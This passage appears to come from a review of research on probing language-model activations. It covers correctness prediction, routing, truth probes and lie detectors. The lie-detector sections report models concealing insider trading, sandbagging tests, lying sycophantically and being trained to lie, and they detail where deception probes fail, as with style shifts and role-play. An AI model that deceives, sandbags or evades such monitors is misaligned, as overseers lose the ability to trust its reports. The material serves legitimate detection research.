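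Stated confidence was usually the weakest method, but it clearly beat the probe in one case, Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, with an AUROC of 0.91 compared with 0.84. For the same model, stated confidence was also the best method on GSM8K, though its AUROC was only 0.60.

Training the probe on about 160 questions gave fairly good results, and training it on 2,560 matched the full training set of 48,540. The threshold transfers less well than the ranking. A classifier for Llama 3.3 70B that used the direction and threshold from TriviaQA was 52% accurate on arithmetic, despite the AUROC of 0.84. A classifier trained on arithmetic was 94% accurate.

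### Why "I don't know" scores lowest

Some of the models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt asked for an answer. The questions that led to these replies had the lowest probe scores, below those of questions the model answered incorrectly.

The training method accounts for part of this, because the researchers counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Suppose such replies make up a share $q$ of the wrong answers. If $\mu_+$, $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$ and $\mu_{\text{idk}}$ are the average activations for correct answers, failed attempts and "I don't know" replies, the probe's direction is

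$$w = (1-q)(\mu_+ - \mu_{\text{wrong}}) + q(\mu_+ - \mu_{\text{idk}}).$$

The second term points away from the "I don't know" replies, so it tends to lower their scores.

The other likely reason is that the direction tracks something like confidence. A model that replies "I don't know" probably has very little relevant information, whereas a wrong answer can be close to correct. For Mistral 7B, the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had some of the highest scores, and the model got both right. A. A. Milne's also scored high, but the model was wrong by ten years. High scores seem to go with famous people, which fits confidence better than correctness.

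### Difficulty for people and for models

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes directly on mathematics and programming questions. The probes read activations at one of the last few tokens of the prompt, after the question and before the answer. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the probes for two Qwen coding models reached AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.91. A classifier given only the words of the question scored 0.84 and 0.86, so the text alone contained much of the signal.

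Their main experiment compared how well probes read a problem's difficulty for humans and its difficulty for the model. It used problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), whose human difficulty ratings are calculated from students' results. To measure difficulty for the model, the researchers sampled several answers to each problem and recorded the share that was right. They trained separate probes for the two kinds of difficulty and measured each by its rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order is perfect and 0 when it is unrelated to the true order.

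The probes predicted how hard a problem is for humans better than they predicted the model's own success rate, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 versus 0.40 to 0.64. Noisy labels may explain part of the gap. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, each success rate came from only five answers, so a problem the model solves 80% of the time would score five out of five about a third of the time. But the two Qwen models had 50 answers per problem, and their correlations were still only 0.64.

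A problem's difficulty for people is related to its difficulty for a model, but the two are distinct. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's predictions of the model's success identified its failures better than human difficulty ratings did. The correlation between the predictions and the human ratings fell from about 0.65 with low reasoning effort to about 0.45 with high effort. GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

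Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict, with the average AUROC on three mathematics datasets falling from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. The separate results are more mixed:

| Test set | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
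| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| AMC (not in the average) | 2,975 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Most of the fall in the average comes from AIME, a competition with 30 questions. At high effort the model got 28 of them right, so the probe's score of 0.38 depends on how it ranked the two wrong answers. Without AIME, the average would have fallen only from 0.81 to 0.77. The decline on AMC is better evidence because that test set is large. There was no decline on MATH, which is larger still.

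### Does the direction depend on the task?

The trivia probe failed on GSM8K, but probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on GSM8K reached AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.78 on new GSM8K questions. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which both studies tested, the trivia direction scored 0.60 and a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.78.

The simplest explanation is that success on word problems lies along a different direction from success on trivia. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' results support this. When they trained their probe on GSM8K instead of TriviaQA, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 50% to between 65% and 67%, so the activations contained some information about success that the trivia direction did not capture. The directions from their smaller datasets were also mostly at right angles to each other, though cities and birth years were a partial exception.

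Transfer within mathematics works much better. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on MATH and tested them on GSM8K, which has easier problems. The AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.73 in six of seven cases. In the seventh, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.52. They did not test transfer from mathematics to programming.

However, the two studies also defined success differently. *No Answer Needed* used a GSM8K prompt whose examples showed only a final number, so the models had to solve multi-step problems without writing out the steps. They got between 11% and 44% right. In the later study, the models could write out their reasoning, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 94.5% right. A model may easily answer a question this way that it couldn't answer otherwise, so even a perfect probe for one set-up could fail on the other.

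Kadavath and colleagues' results help to separate these explanations because their model wrote out its reasoning on GSM8K. Their predictor still scored only 0.62 after training on trivia alone, so preventing the model from writing out its reasoning can't be the full explanation. Training on more varied tasks raised the score to 0.75, which suggests that a predictor can learn something more general than success at trivia, though this involved retraining the whole model. The trivia direction does work on some numerical questions, scoring 0.78 to 0.86 on one-step arithmetic.

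### Does the probe read the model or the question?

If a question is hard for every model, a probe could predict failure without any information about what this particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues tested for this with two 12-billion-parameter models that had different training data. On trivia questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK), its predicted probability of knowing the answer, was 46%. On questions that only model B got right, it was 41%. B's averages on the same two sets were 41% and 48%. The predictions therefore contained a small amount of information specific to each model.

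Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran a similar test with probes. For example, they used either Llama's own activations or Gemma's on the same question to predict whether Llama would answer correctly. On complete test sets, the model's own activations had no reliable advantage. This could be because the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. Their results matched on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

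The researchers then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, the model's own activations predicted correctness better than the best alternative, by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC averaged over layers. On MATH, they did slightly worse than the alternative. The advantage on factual questions was absent in early layers and grew with depth, as expected if it reflects whether the model has retrieved the fact.

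This comparison is biased towards a model's own activations. On these questions Llama fails whenever Gemma succeeds, so signs in Gemma's activations that Gemma will succeed mislead a probe predicting whether Llama will. But that can only happen if the activations contain model-specific information, so the result is still evidence of self-knowledge about facts. For mathematics, what Lugoloobi and colleagues call the model's own difficulty may largely be difficulty for language models in general, because they compared it with human ratings but not with predictions from another model's activations.

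### Choosing which model should answer

Predictions of success can save money if easy questions go to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five models or effort settings and built a router that picks the option $i$ with the highest value of

$$\hat p_i - \lambda \hat c_i,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the predicted chance of success, $\hat c_i$ is the usual cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters.

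Suppose $\lambda = 0.2$, a cheap model costs 0.1 and an expensive one costs 1. If their chances of answering an easy question correctly are 0.80 and 0.95, the values are 0.78 and 0.75, so the question goes to the cheap model. If their chances on a hard question are 0.30 and 0.80, the values are 0.28 and 0.60, so it goes to the expensive model.

On MATH, GPT-OSS-20B at high effort got 92.0% right for $40.00. The router got 92.1% right for $12.56, about 70% less. Most of that saving was available without a probe, because the same model at medium effort got 91.4% right for $11.78. With a higher $\lambda$, the router got 91.7% right for $10.35, which is 0.3 points better than medium effort at a 12% lower cost. A perfect router would have got 95.7% right for $6.37, so better predictions could save much more.

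Routing helps less when one cheap model already answers most questions correctly. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone got 94.5% right for $0.43, while the router got 94.6% right for $0.55. On AIME 2025, the router matched the best model's 28 correct answers at about a third less cost, but 30 questions are too few to show how reliable that saving is.

### Predictions during the reasoning

A probe can also read a model's activations while the model is reasoning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied models that often reach an answer and then check it or try another approach. They trained small probes, many of them linear, to predict whether each intermediate answer was correct from the activation at the end of that stretch of reasoning. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on MATH scored 0.84 on MATH and 0.83 on GSM8K, but one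 trained on GSM8K scored only 0.56 on logic puzzles. Stopping the reasoning once the probe gave an answer a high enough probability of being correct reduced token use by up to 24% with no loss of accuracy.

These probes check an answer the model has already written. Predicting success earlier is harder. When Zhang and colleagues read activations a tenth of the way towards an intermediate answer, the probe's accuracy was 14 points below its peak of 79%. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses a probe to abandon reasoning that is likely to fail. The probe, a small neural network trained on GSM8K, works almost as well on olympiad problems as one trained on them.

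Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that models detect their own errors but express confidence anyway. Their linear probe on complete solutions to mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.96 for Qwen2.5-3B, but only 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B. For the 3B model, a probe on the first step alone scored 0.79, and a word-based classifier on the same text scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues take the gap between these last two scores as a sign that the model conceals its awareness of errors.

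A word-based classifier is weak, though, and a better one might find the same signs of error in the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested this on logic questions with a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe predicted success from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for the probabilities the model gave its own tokens. On a second, harder set of questions, the probe scored 0.68, and so did a baseline that combined those probabilities with simple facts about the question, such as the length of the proof. Adding the activations to this baseline raised its score to 0.73, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true gain could be zero.

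Kirin removed the effect of difficulty by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it detected more than difficulty. But a separate language model, fine-tuned to judge the same 48 tokens of text, did so in 72%. The signal was strongest in pairs where the wrong answer came sooner, which suggests that both were detecting signs of a quick answer. On GSM8K, the probe scored the right answer higher in only 53% of pairs, which is consistent with chance.

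An error that a probe can predict may still be hard to correct. Yuan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write 12 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest probe score. This gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for picking one at random and 75% for picking the most common answer. Removing the probe's error direction from the activations improved accuracy by at most 4 points.

Some errors are also much harder to detect than others. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, restarted failed solutions by Qwen3 models from many intermediate points to see where success was still possible. Their probe for correctness had an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that used features of the text such as its length and the frequency of backtracking. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe for the 8B model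 missed 47% of failures where the model could still have reached the right answer from every point tested, and 81% of failures where a single step had ruined a promising solution. No single probe located that step more accurately than a rule that guesses a late step from the length of the solution.

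## Can a probe tell true statements from false ones, and lies from honest answers?

In large models, a linear probe can separate simple true statements from false ones with more than 95% accuracy, even on a topic absent from its training data. Probes for lying also do well on lies that resemble their training examples, but can fall to chance or below on other kinds. The probes in the previous section predict whether a model's own answer will be right, whereas a truth probe classifies a given statement as true or false, whoever wrote it. Detecting lies is harder because a lie is a statement the speaker believes is false. If a model names the wrong capital of Australia because it doesn't know the right one, it has made a mistake, and a lie detector shouldn't flag it.

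### Finding truth without labels

Truth labels come from people, who can't always check what a model writes. Burns and colleagues therefore looked for truth using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, needs a set of yes-or-no questions but not the answers.

The model reads each question twice, for example "Are cats mammals?" followed once by "Yes" and once by "No". The two activations differ in their final word and in whether the answer is true. To remove the effect of the word, the researchers subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No". A linear probe then turns the two remaining vectors into $p^+$, the probability that the "Yes" version is true, and $p^-$, the same for the "No" version. Training minimises the average over all questions of

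$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe trained on this term alone could output 0.5 every time. The second term, the confidence loss, prevents this by pushing the smaller probability towards zero.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
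| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The top two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so the method finds an axis without showing which end means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each test set with each end treated as "true" and kept the higher accuracy, which slightly overstates the accuracy of a probe that performs near chance.

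Averaged over five models and ten datasets, contrast-consistent search was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of contrast-consistent search went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Such prompts did not mislead most of the other models, so the same test was not possible on them.

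The method can fail because properties other than truth can satisfy the same loss. If each prompt mentions which answer a professor prefers, exactly one of the two versions agrees with the professor, so a probe for agreement could reach zero loss without detecting truth. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the averages removes the most salient difference between the two versions, but the next most salient one may not be knowledge.

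### Six topics and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used labels instead. They argued that representing whether a statement is false helps a model predict what comes next. For example, a text that says the sun orbits the Earth is likely to correct the mistake later. They also explained how a model could write a falsehood and represent it as false only afterwards. After writing "Pluto is the smallest", a model has few true ways to finish the sentence. GPT-4 finished it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is wrong.

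Their dataset contains 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false statements by swapping in a property of something else, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". The classifier was a small neural network rather than a linear probe, and it was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. On OPT-6.7B, its accuracy averaged 71% at the best of five layers, with 81% for cities and 61% for animals. Showing the model a few labelled examples and asking it whether a statement was true gave 54%. On LLaMA-2 7B, the classifier's average reached 83%.

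Changing the topic is a fairly mild test because the sentences keep the same form. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the classifier for a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters and added negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy was 81% to 83% on scientific facts, depending on the layer, but 37% to 41% on negated facts, well below chance. A classifier that ignored the "not" would give a statement and its negation the same score, so it would get about 18% of the negations right. The "not" therefore had some effect on the scores, but not enough to reverse them reliably.

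Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original, unnegated facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on negated facts rose to only 53–60%. They concluded that the classifier had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data, rather than truth itself.

### Simple statements, larger models

*The Geometry of Truth* responded to this criticism with datasets of short, uncontroversial statements. To find where a model represents whether a statement is true, the researchers used two prompts that differed only in whether the last statement placed Chicago (false) or Toronto (true) in Canada. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one layer and token at a time, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". In LLaMA-2-13B, copying activations shifted the answer at the city's name,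 at the end of the statement and at the position where the model was about to answer. The name comes too early to reflect the whole claim, so they trained their probes on activations at the full stop.

They also tested whether such probes merely detect plausible text. For statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B gives the text is 0.85. For negated statements it is −0.63, because "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. A probe they trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where likely text tends to be false, while probes for truth transferred much better.

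The interventions are harder to interpret. When the training data included negations, adding the difference of means to the activations of false statements moved LLaMA-2-13B 85% of the way to treating them as true, and subtracting it from those of true statements moved the model 97% of the way to treating them as false. But adding the direction for likely text, which is a poor truth probe, also moved the model 70% of the way to treating false statements as true. All these interventions used Spanish translations, where truth and text probability correlate at 0.95, so part of the effect may come from plausibility. The simple statements also can't separate truth from closely related properties such as "commonly believed".

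### Truth and polarity

*The Geometry of Truth* includes a clue about why negation causes trouble. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true statements about cities and the corresponding direction for their negations are opposite in early layers. They are at right angles in somewhat later layers and roughly parallel after that. In *Truth Is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler account for such patterns with two directions instead of one. They model the activation of a statement as

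$$a \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction. The vector $t_P$ has a different meaning, because $\tau p$ is 1 whenever the claim without its "not" is true. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both have $\tau p = 1$.

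Suppose $\mu$ is zero, $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 2)$. A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements then points along $(1, 2)$. If the training data contains equally many affirmative and negated statements, $t_P$ cancels and the probe points along $(1, 0)$.

| Statement | Activation | Score, affirmative training | Score, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
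| Paris is in Spain (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative probe ranks the negated statements backwards. In general, its gap between true and false negations is proportional to $\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$, so the ranking is reversed if $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, random if the two are equally long, and correct if $t_P$ is shorter. The change from opposite to parallel directions in LLaMA-2-13B would occur if $t_P$ shrank relative to $t_G$ from layer to layer.

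The formula may also explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's extra training data helped so little. Their 550 negations made up about 3% of the training statements, so a difference of means would still contain 93% of $t_P$. This figure is only a rough guide because their classifiers were neural networks rather than differences of means.

Bürger and colleagues' classifier separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy, and its accuracy on more realistic lies was 95%. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests a two-dimensional probe of this kind on deception, along with other methods.

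### From false statements to lies

A truth probe could catch a lie if the model represents its own statement as false while making it. But someone can deceive without saying anything false. If a previous owner crashed a car, its seller might answer a question about past accidents with "I've never crashed it", which is true but misleading. A probe that detects only falsehood is unsuited to catching this kind of deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false.

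Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, instead trained a probe for the intention to deceive. Their training data paired simple facts with instructions to be honest or deceptive, a method that *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* later reused. They tested the probe in more realistic settings, where Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading, deliberately did badly on a test, or played characters with a reason to lie.

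The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. It caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies when the threshold was set so that 1% of ordinary chat replies triggered an alarm. That is a strong result for a probe trained on simple facts, but if only one reply in a thousand were deceptive, about ten of every eleven alarms would be false.

The probe also seems to react to deception as a subject, not only to the intention to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that it sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and that a follow-up study found such probes flagging fiction and role-play. They applied the recipe to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten deception datasets. The average AUROC was 0.689. It was 0.984 on a game whose instructions call for lying, 0.518 on deliberate underperformance, and 0.374 on a MASK benchmark set in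 which the model is pressured to misstate facts it knows.

An example from Natarajan and colleagues may help explain the below-chance score. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about the 737 MAX's software problems before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. They suggest that the generic probe gives truthful answers high deception scores when the role calls for a lie.

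Probes trained on each dataset's own examples scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the classes, but the instruction pairs did not yield a direction that separated them well. Some of the near-perfect scores may come from shortcuts specific to one dataset.

### Is there one truth direction?

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have both general and specialised truth directions. They built datasets for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They added two kinds of lie. In sycophantic lying, the model first answers a science question, then switches to the answer preferred by a user who claims expertise. In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be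 dishonest, and a true statement counts as the lie because it breaks that instruction. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | The same domain | Above 0.95 |
| One of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | About 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
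| All domains together | Each domain | About as high as the best individual probes |

The score of 0.28 reflects two conflicting definitions of honesty as well as a failure to transfer. In the expectation-inverted data, true statements are labelled as lies, so a probe that fits those labels will tend to rank ordinary facts backwards. But a probe that tracked literal truth regardless of the prompt would score close to 0 on the expectation-inverted data, and the probes for ordinary truth did not. The instruction to be dishonest therefore seems to change how the model represents the statements.

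Part of the difficulty in detecting sycophantic lies arises in post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Probes trained on the kinds of truth other than ethical truth scored 0.74 on these lies in the base version of the 70B model, but 0.62 in the chat version. Some of these cases may not be lies, since a model that changes its answer after hearing from someone with a doctorate might be deferring to an expert. Whether the answer is a lie depends on what counts as the model's belief.

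Successful joint training shows that one direction can fit all the domains at once, but not that the model has a single concept of truth. Suppose one entry of the activation vector, $h_1$, tracks truth in geography and stays near zero in arithmetic, while another, $h_2$, tracks truth in arithmetic and stays near zero in geography. The score $h_1 + h_2$ works for both subjects, although neither entry represents truth in general. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility.

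To look for both general and domain-specific directions, the researchers trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations and repeated the process. The first five directions each worked across the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. After removing the directions that several domains share, the researchers still found directions that worked well in one domain and were close to chance elsewhere.

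Steering results fit the idea that the general direction is a sum of specialised ones. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. On average, the specialised directions raised the odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one by about 5%, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small, and the general direction also includes sycophancy, which has little to do with factual questions.

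The angle between two directions can be a poor guide to whether they detect the same thing. Ying and colleagues compared probes $w_A$ and $w_B$ with a version of cosine similarity that uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

This measure explained 98% of the variance in AUROC between domains, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Activations barely vary in most of their thousands of dimensions, so two probes can have very different weights there and still give similar scores. Nearly perpendicular directions are therefore weaker evidence of separate concepts than they seem. The 98% is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe transfers well if its scores are similar to those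 of a probe trained on the target domain. Computing the measure also takes labels from that domain, so we can't use it to predict whether a probe will fail on a kind of lie for which we have no examples.

Lie detectors can fail to transfer even when they aren't linear. Researchers at Anthropic elicited lies from open models in 12 settings, then retrained the same models to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on kinds left out.

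### Pirates and Shakespeare

A change of tone can also make a probe fail, even when the kind of lie stays the same. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tests probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions after being told to be honest or to give false answers, and probes separated the two cases with an AUROC of at least 0.998. The study then repeated the test in eight styles, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English, slang and sarcasm.

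| Training data | Test data | 4B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral style | Eight other styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Neutral and four other styles | The remaining four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

Trained on neutral text, the probe for the 27B model did no better than guessing on the new styles. Training on a few styles restored nearly perfect scores on styles the probe had not seen, so the larger model still represented the difference. The first probe had apparently relied on features that exist only in neutral text. Varied training data fixes this problem easily, but the test covers new styles of the same task, not new kinds of lie.

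A single direction also did worse than several in this study. A probe using only the main axis of variation in the activations had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.80, depending on the model. With the top five axes, the AUROC was above 0.90 for every model. The probes were not just measuring the model's uncertainty about its next word, because removing the part of the signal that uncertainty could explain lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

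The probes may still be detecting something other than deception. According to a summary of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, 29% to 41% of the examples labelled "deceptive" might not involve deception, since the models sometimes answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. Excluding these examples did not change the AUROC, which suggests that the probes largely detect the instruction. This matters because a model that starts lying of its own accord has no such instruction in its prompt.

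### Choosing what to contrast

If probes pick up so much from the instruction, its wording should affect how well they work. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the layer, the tokens, the set of facts and the pair of honest and deceptive instructions. They calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
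| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

They take this as evidence that the probes capture a type of deceptive intent rather than the content of the facts. But the shares depend on the options they tried. For Gemma, they compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, and the choice of layer would presumably have mattered more if they had included the first few.

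The best instruction pair varied by dataset. Natarajan and colleagues wrote pairs for 16 types of deception, such as white lies, bluffing and concealment. Choosing the one probe that did best on a small validation set raised the average AUROC over the ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best type for each dataset raised it to 0.797, with the largest gain on the MASK facts, from 0.374 to 0.697. The 0.797 figure is too optimistic as a forecast because the researchers chose the types using the test scores. The best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance.

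A fairer test is to choose the probe by the type of deception alone. On synthetic data, the matching probe beat the generic one for 12 of the 16 types, but it was among the top three probes for only 8. A targeted probe can therefore help when the type of deception is known in advance, but the types overlap too much for 16 separate detectors.

Another approach is to restrict a probe to the parts of the activation that are more likely to transfer between datasets. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and as honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three main axes along which these averages differed. Probes that used only an activation's position on these axes transferred better between most pairs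 of deception datasets than probes on the full activation, but they did somewhat worse on data from the same source as their training data.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* uses a language model to rate each component of the activations. The model reads the texts with the highest and lowest values on that component and judges whether the difference between them looks like deception in general. Probes on the highest-rated components closed 78% of the gap to the best possible choice of components on an insider-trading dataset, but only 25% on sandbagging.

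### Models trained to lie

Most of these studies get a model to lie by instructing it or giving it a role. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) also tested detectors on 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait, in this case lying. Cooney checked the models' written reasoning to confirm that they believed the opposite of what they said. Two activation probes and two other detectors were tested on prompted lies by 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and all four worked better on more capable models. Both probes did much worse on the model organisms.

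Only a language model that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Part of its advantage comes from the checks, which favoured model organisms whose beliefs are visible in their reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

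## Can a probe read what a model believes, or what it takes others to believe?

Researchers use the word "belief" in three ways when they study language models. A model may track what a character in a story believes. It may hold a probability distribution over the hidden causes of the text it is reading, which helps it predict the next token. Or it may have beliefs of its own. Probes can read a character's belief in short stories, although small changes to the prompt can lower their accuracy. They can also read probabilities over hidden causes in very small models. The evidence that probes can read a model's own beliefs is much weaker. A probe's readings can reverse when a model plays a role, and probes that detect lies told on instruction do much worse on models trained to lie.

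### What a character believes

Psychologists use the false-belief task to test whether children understand that other people can be wrong. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket distinguishes Sally's belief from reality.

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for the same separation in activations. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement about the pitcher to each story and labelled it from both Noor's point of view and an all-knowing observer's.

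| Noor saw the swap | Statement about the pitcher | True in the story | True according to Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | It contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | It contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | It contains oat milk | No | Yes |

They trained their probes on attention heads instead of the residual stream. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. For every head in Mistral-7B-Instruct, they fitted one logistic regression to the observer's labels and another to the character's, using the head's output at the last token. Probes on many heads could predict the observer's view. For the character's view, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

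Noor's view is harder to read because it depends on both whether she saw the swap and whether the statement is true. A statement is true according to Noor if she saw the swap and the statement is true, or if she missed the swap and the statement is false. No weighted sum of those two facts gives the right answer in all four rows, for the same reason that a linear probe could not tell black from white discs in Othello. If a linear probe can read Noor's view from an attention head, the model has probably already combined the facts.

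Zhu and colleagues also trained a probe to identify which of the four rows a story and statement belonged to. This is weaker evidence of a combined representation, because the probe can pick out each row with a separate weighted sum of the two facts, even if the model doesn't combine them.

They then steered the heads along this probe's direction for the last row, where the statement is true for the character and false in the story. The table shows how often two models answered questions about the character's belief correctly.

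| Model | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering along random directions had little effect, so the probe had found a direction that influences the answers. Mistral improved overall. DeepSeek got more false-belief stories right but more true-belief stories wrong, and it solved both versions of a story barely more often than before. Steering may have pushed DeepSeek towards answering as if the character had missed the change, regardless of whether the character had. The direction also raised Mistral's accuracy from 30% to 40% on a related task, predicting what a mistaken character would do next.

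### How robust are these probes?

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the probing on the residual streams of 12 Pythia and Llama-2 models. The observer's view was generally readable from the first layers, while the character's view became readable only in the middle layers. Probes worked better on larger models, and fine-tuning helped the smaller models most. With randomly shuffled labels, the probes fell to chance, which shows that they had not just memorised their examples. This test doesn't rule out shortcuts in the stories, because a shortcut would no longer predict the labels once they were shuffled.

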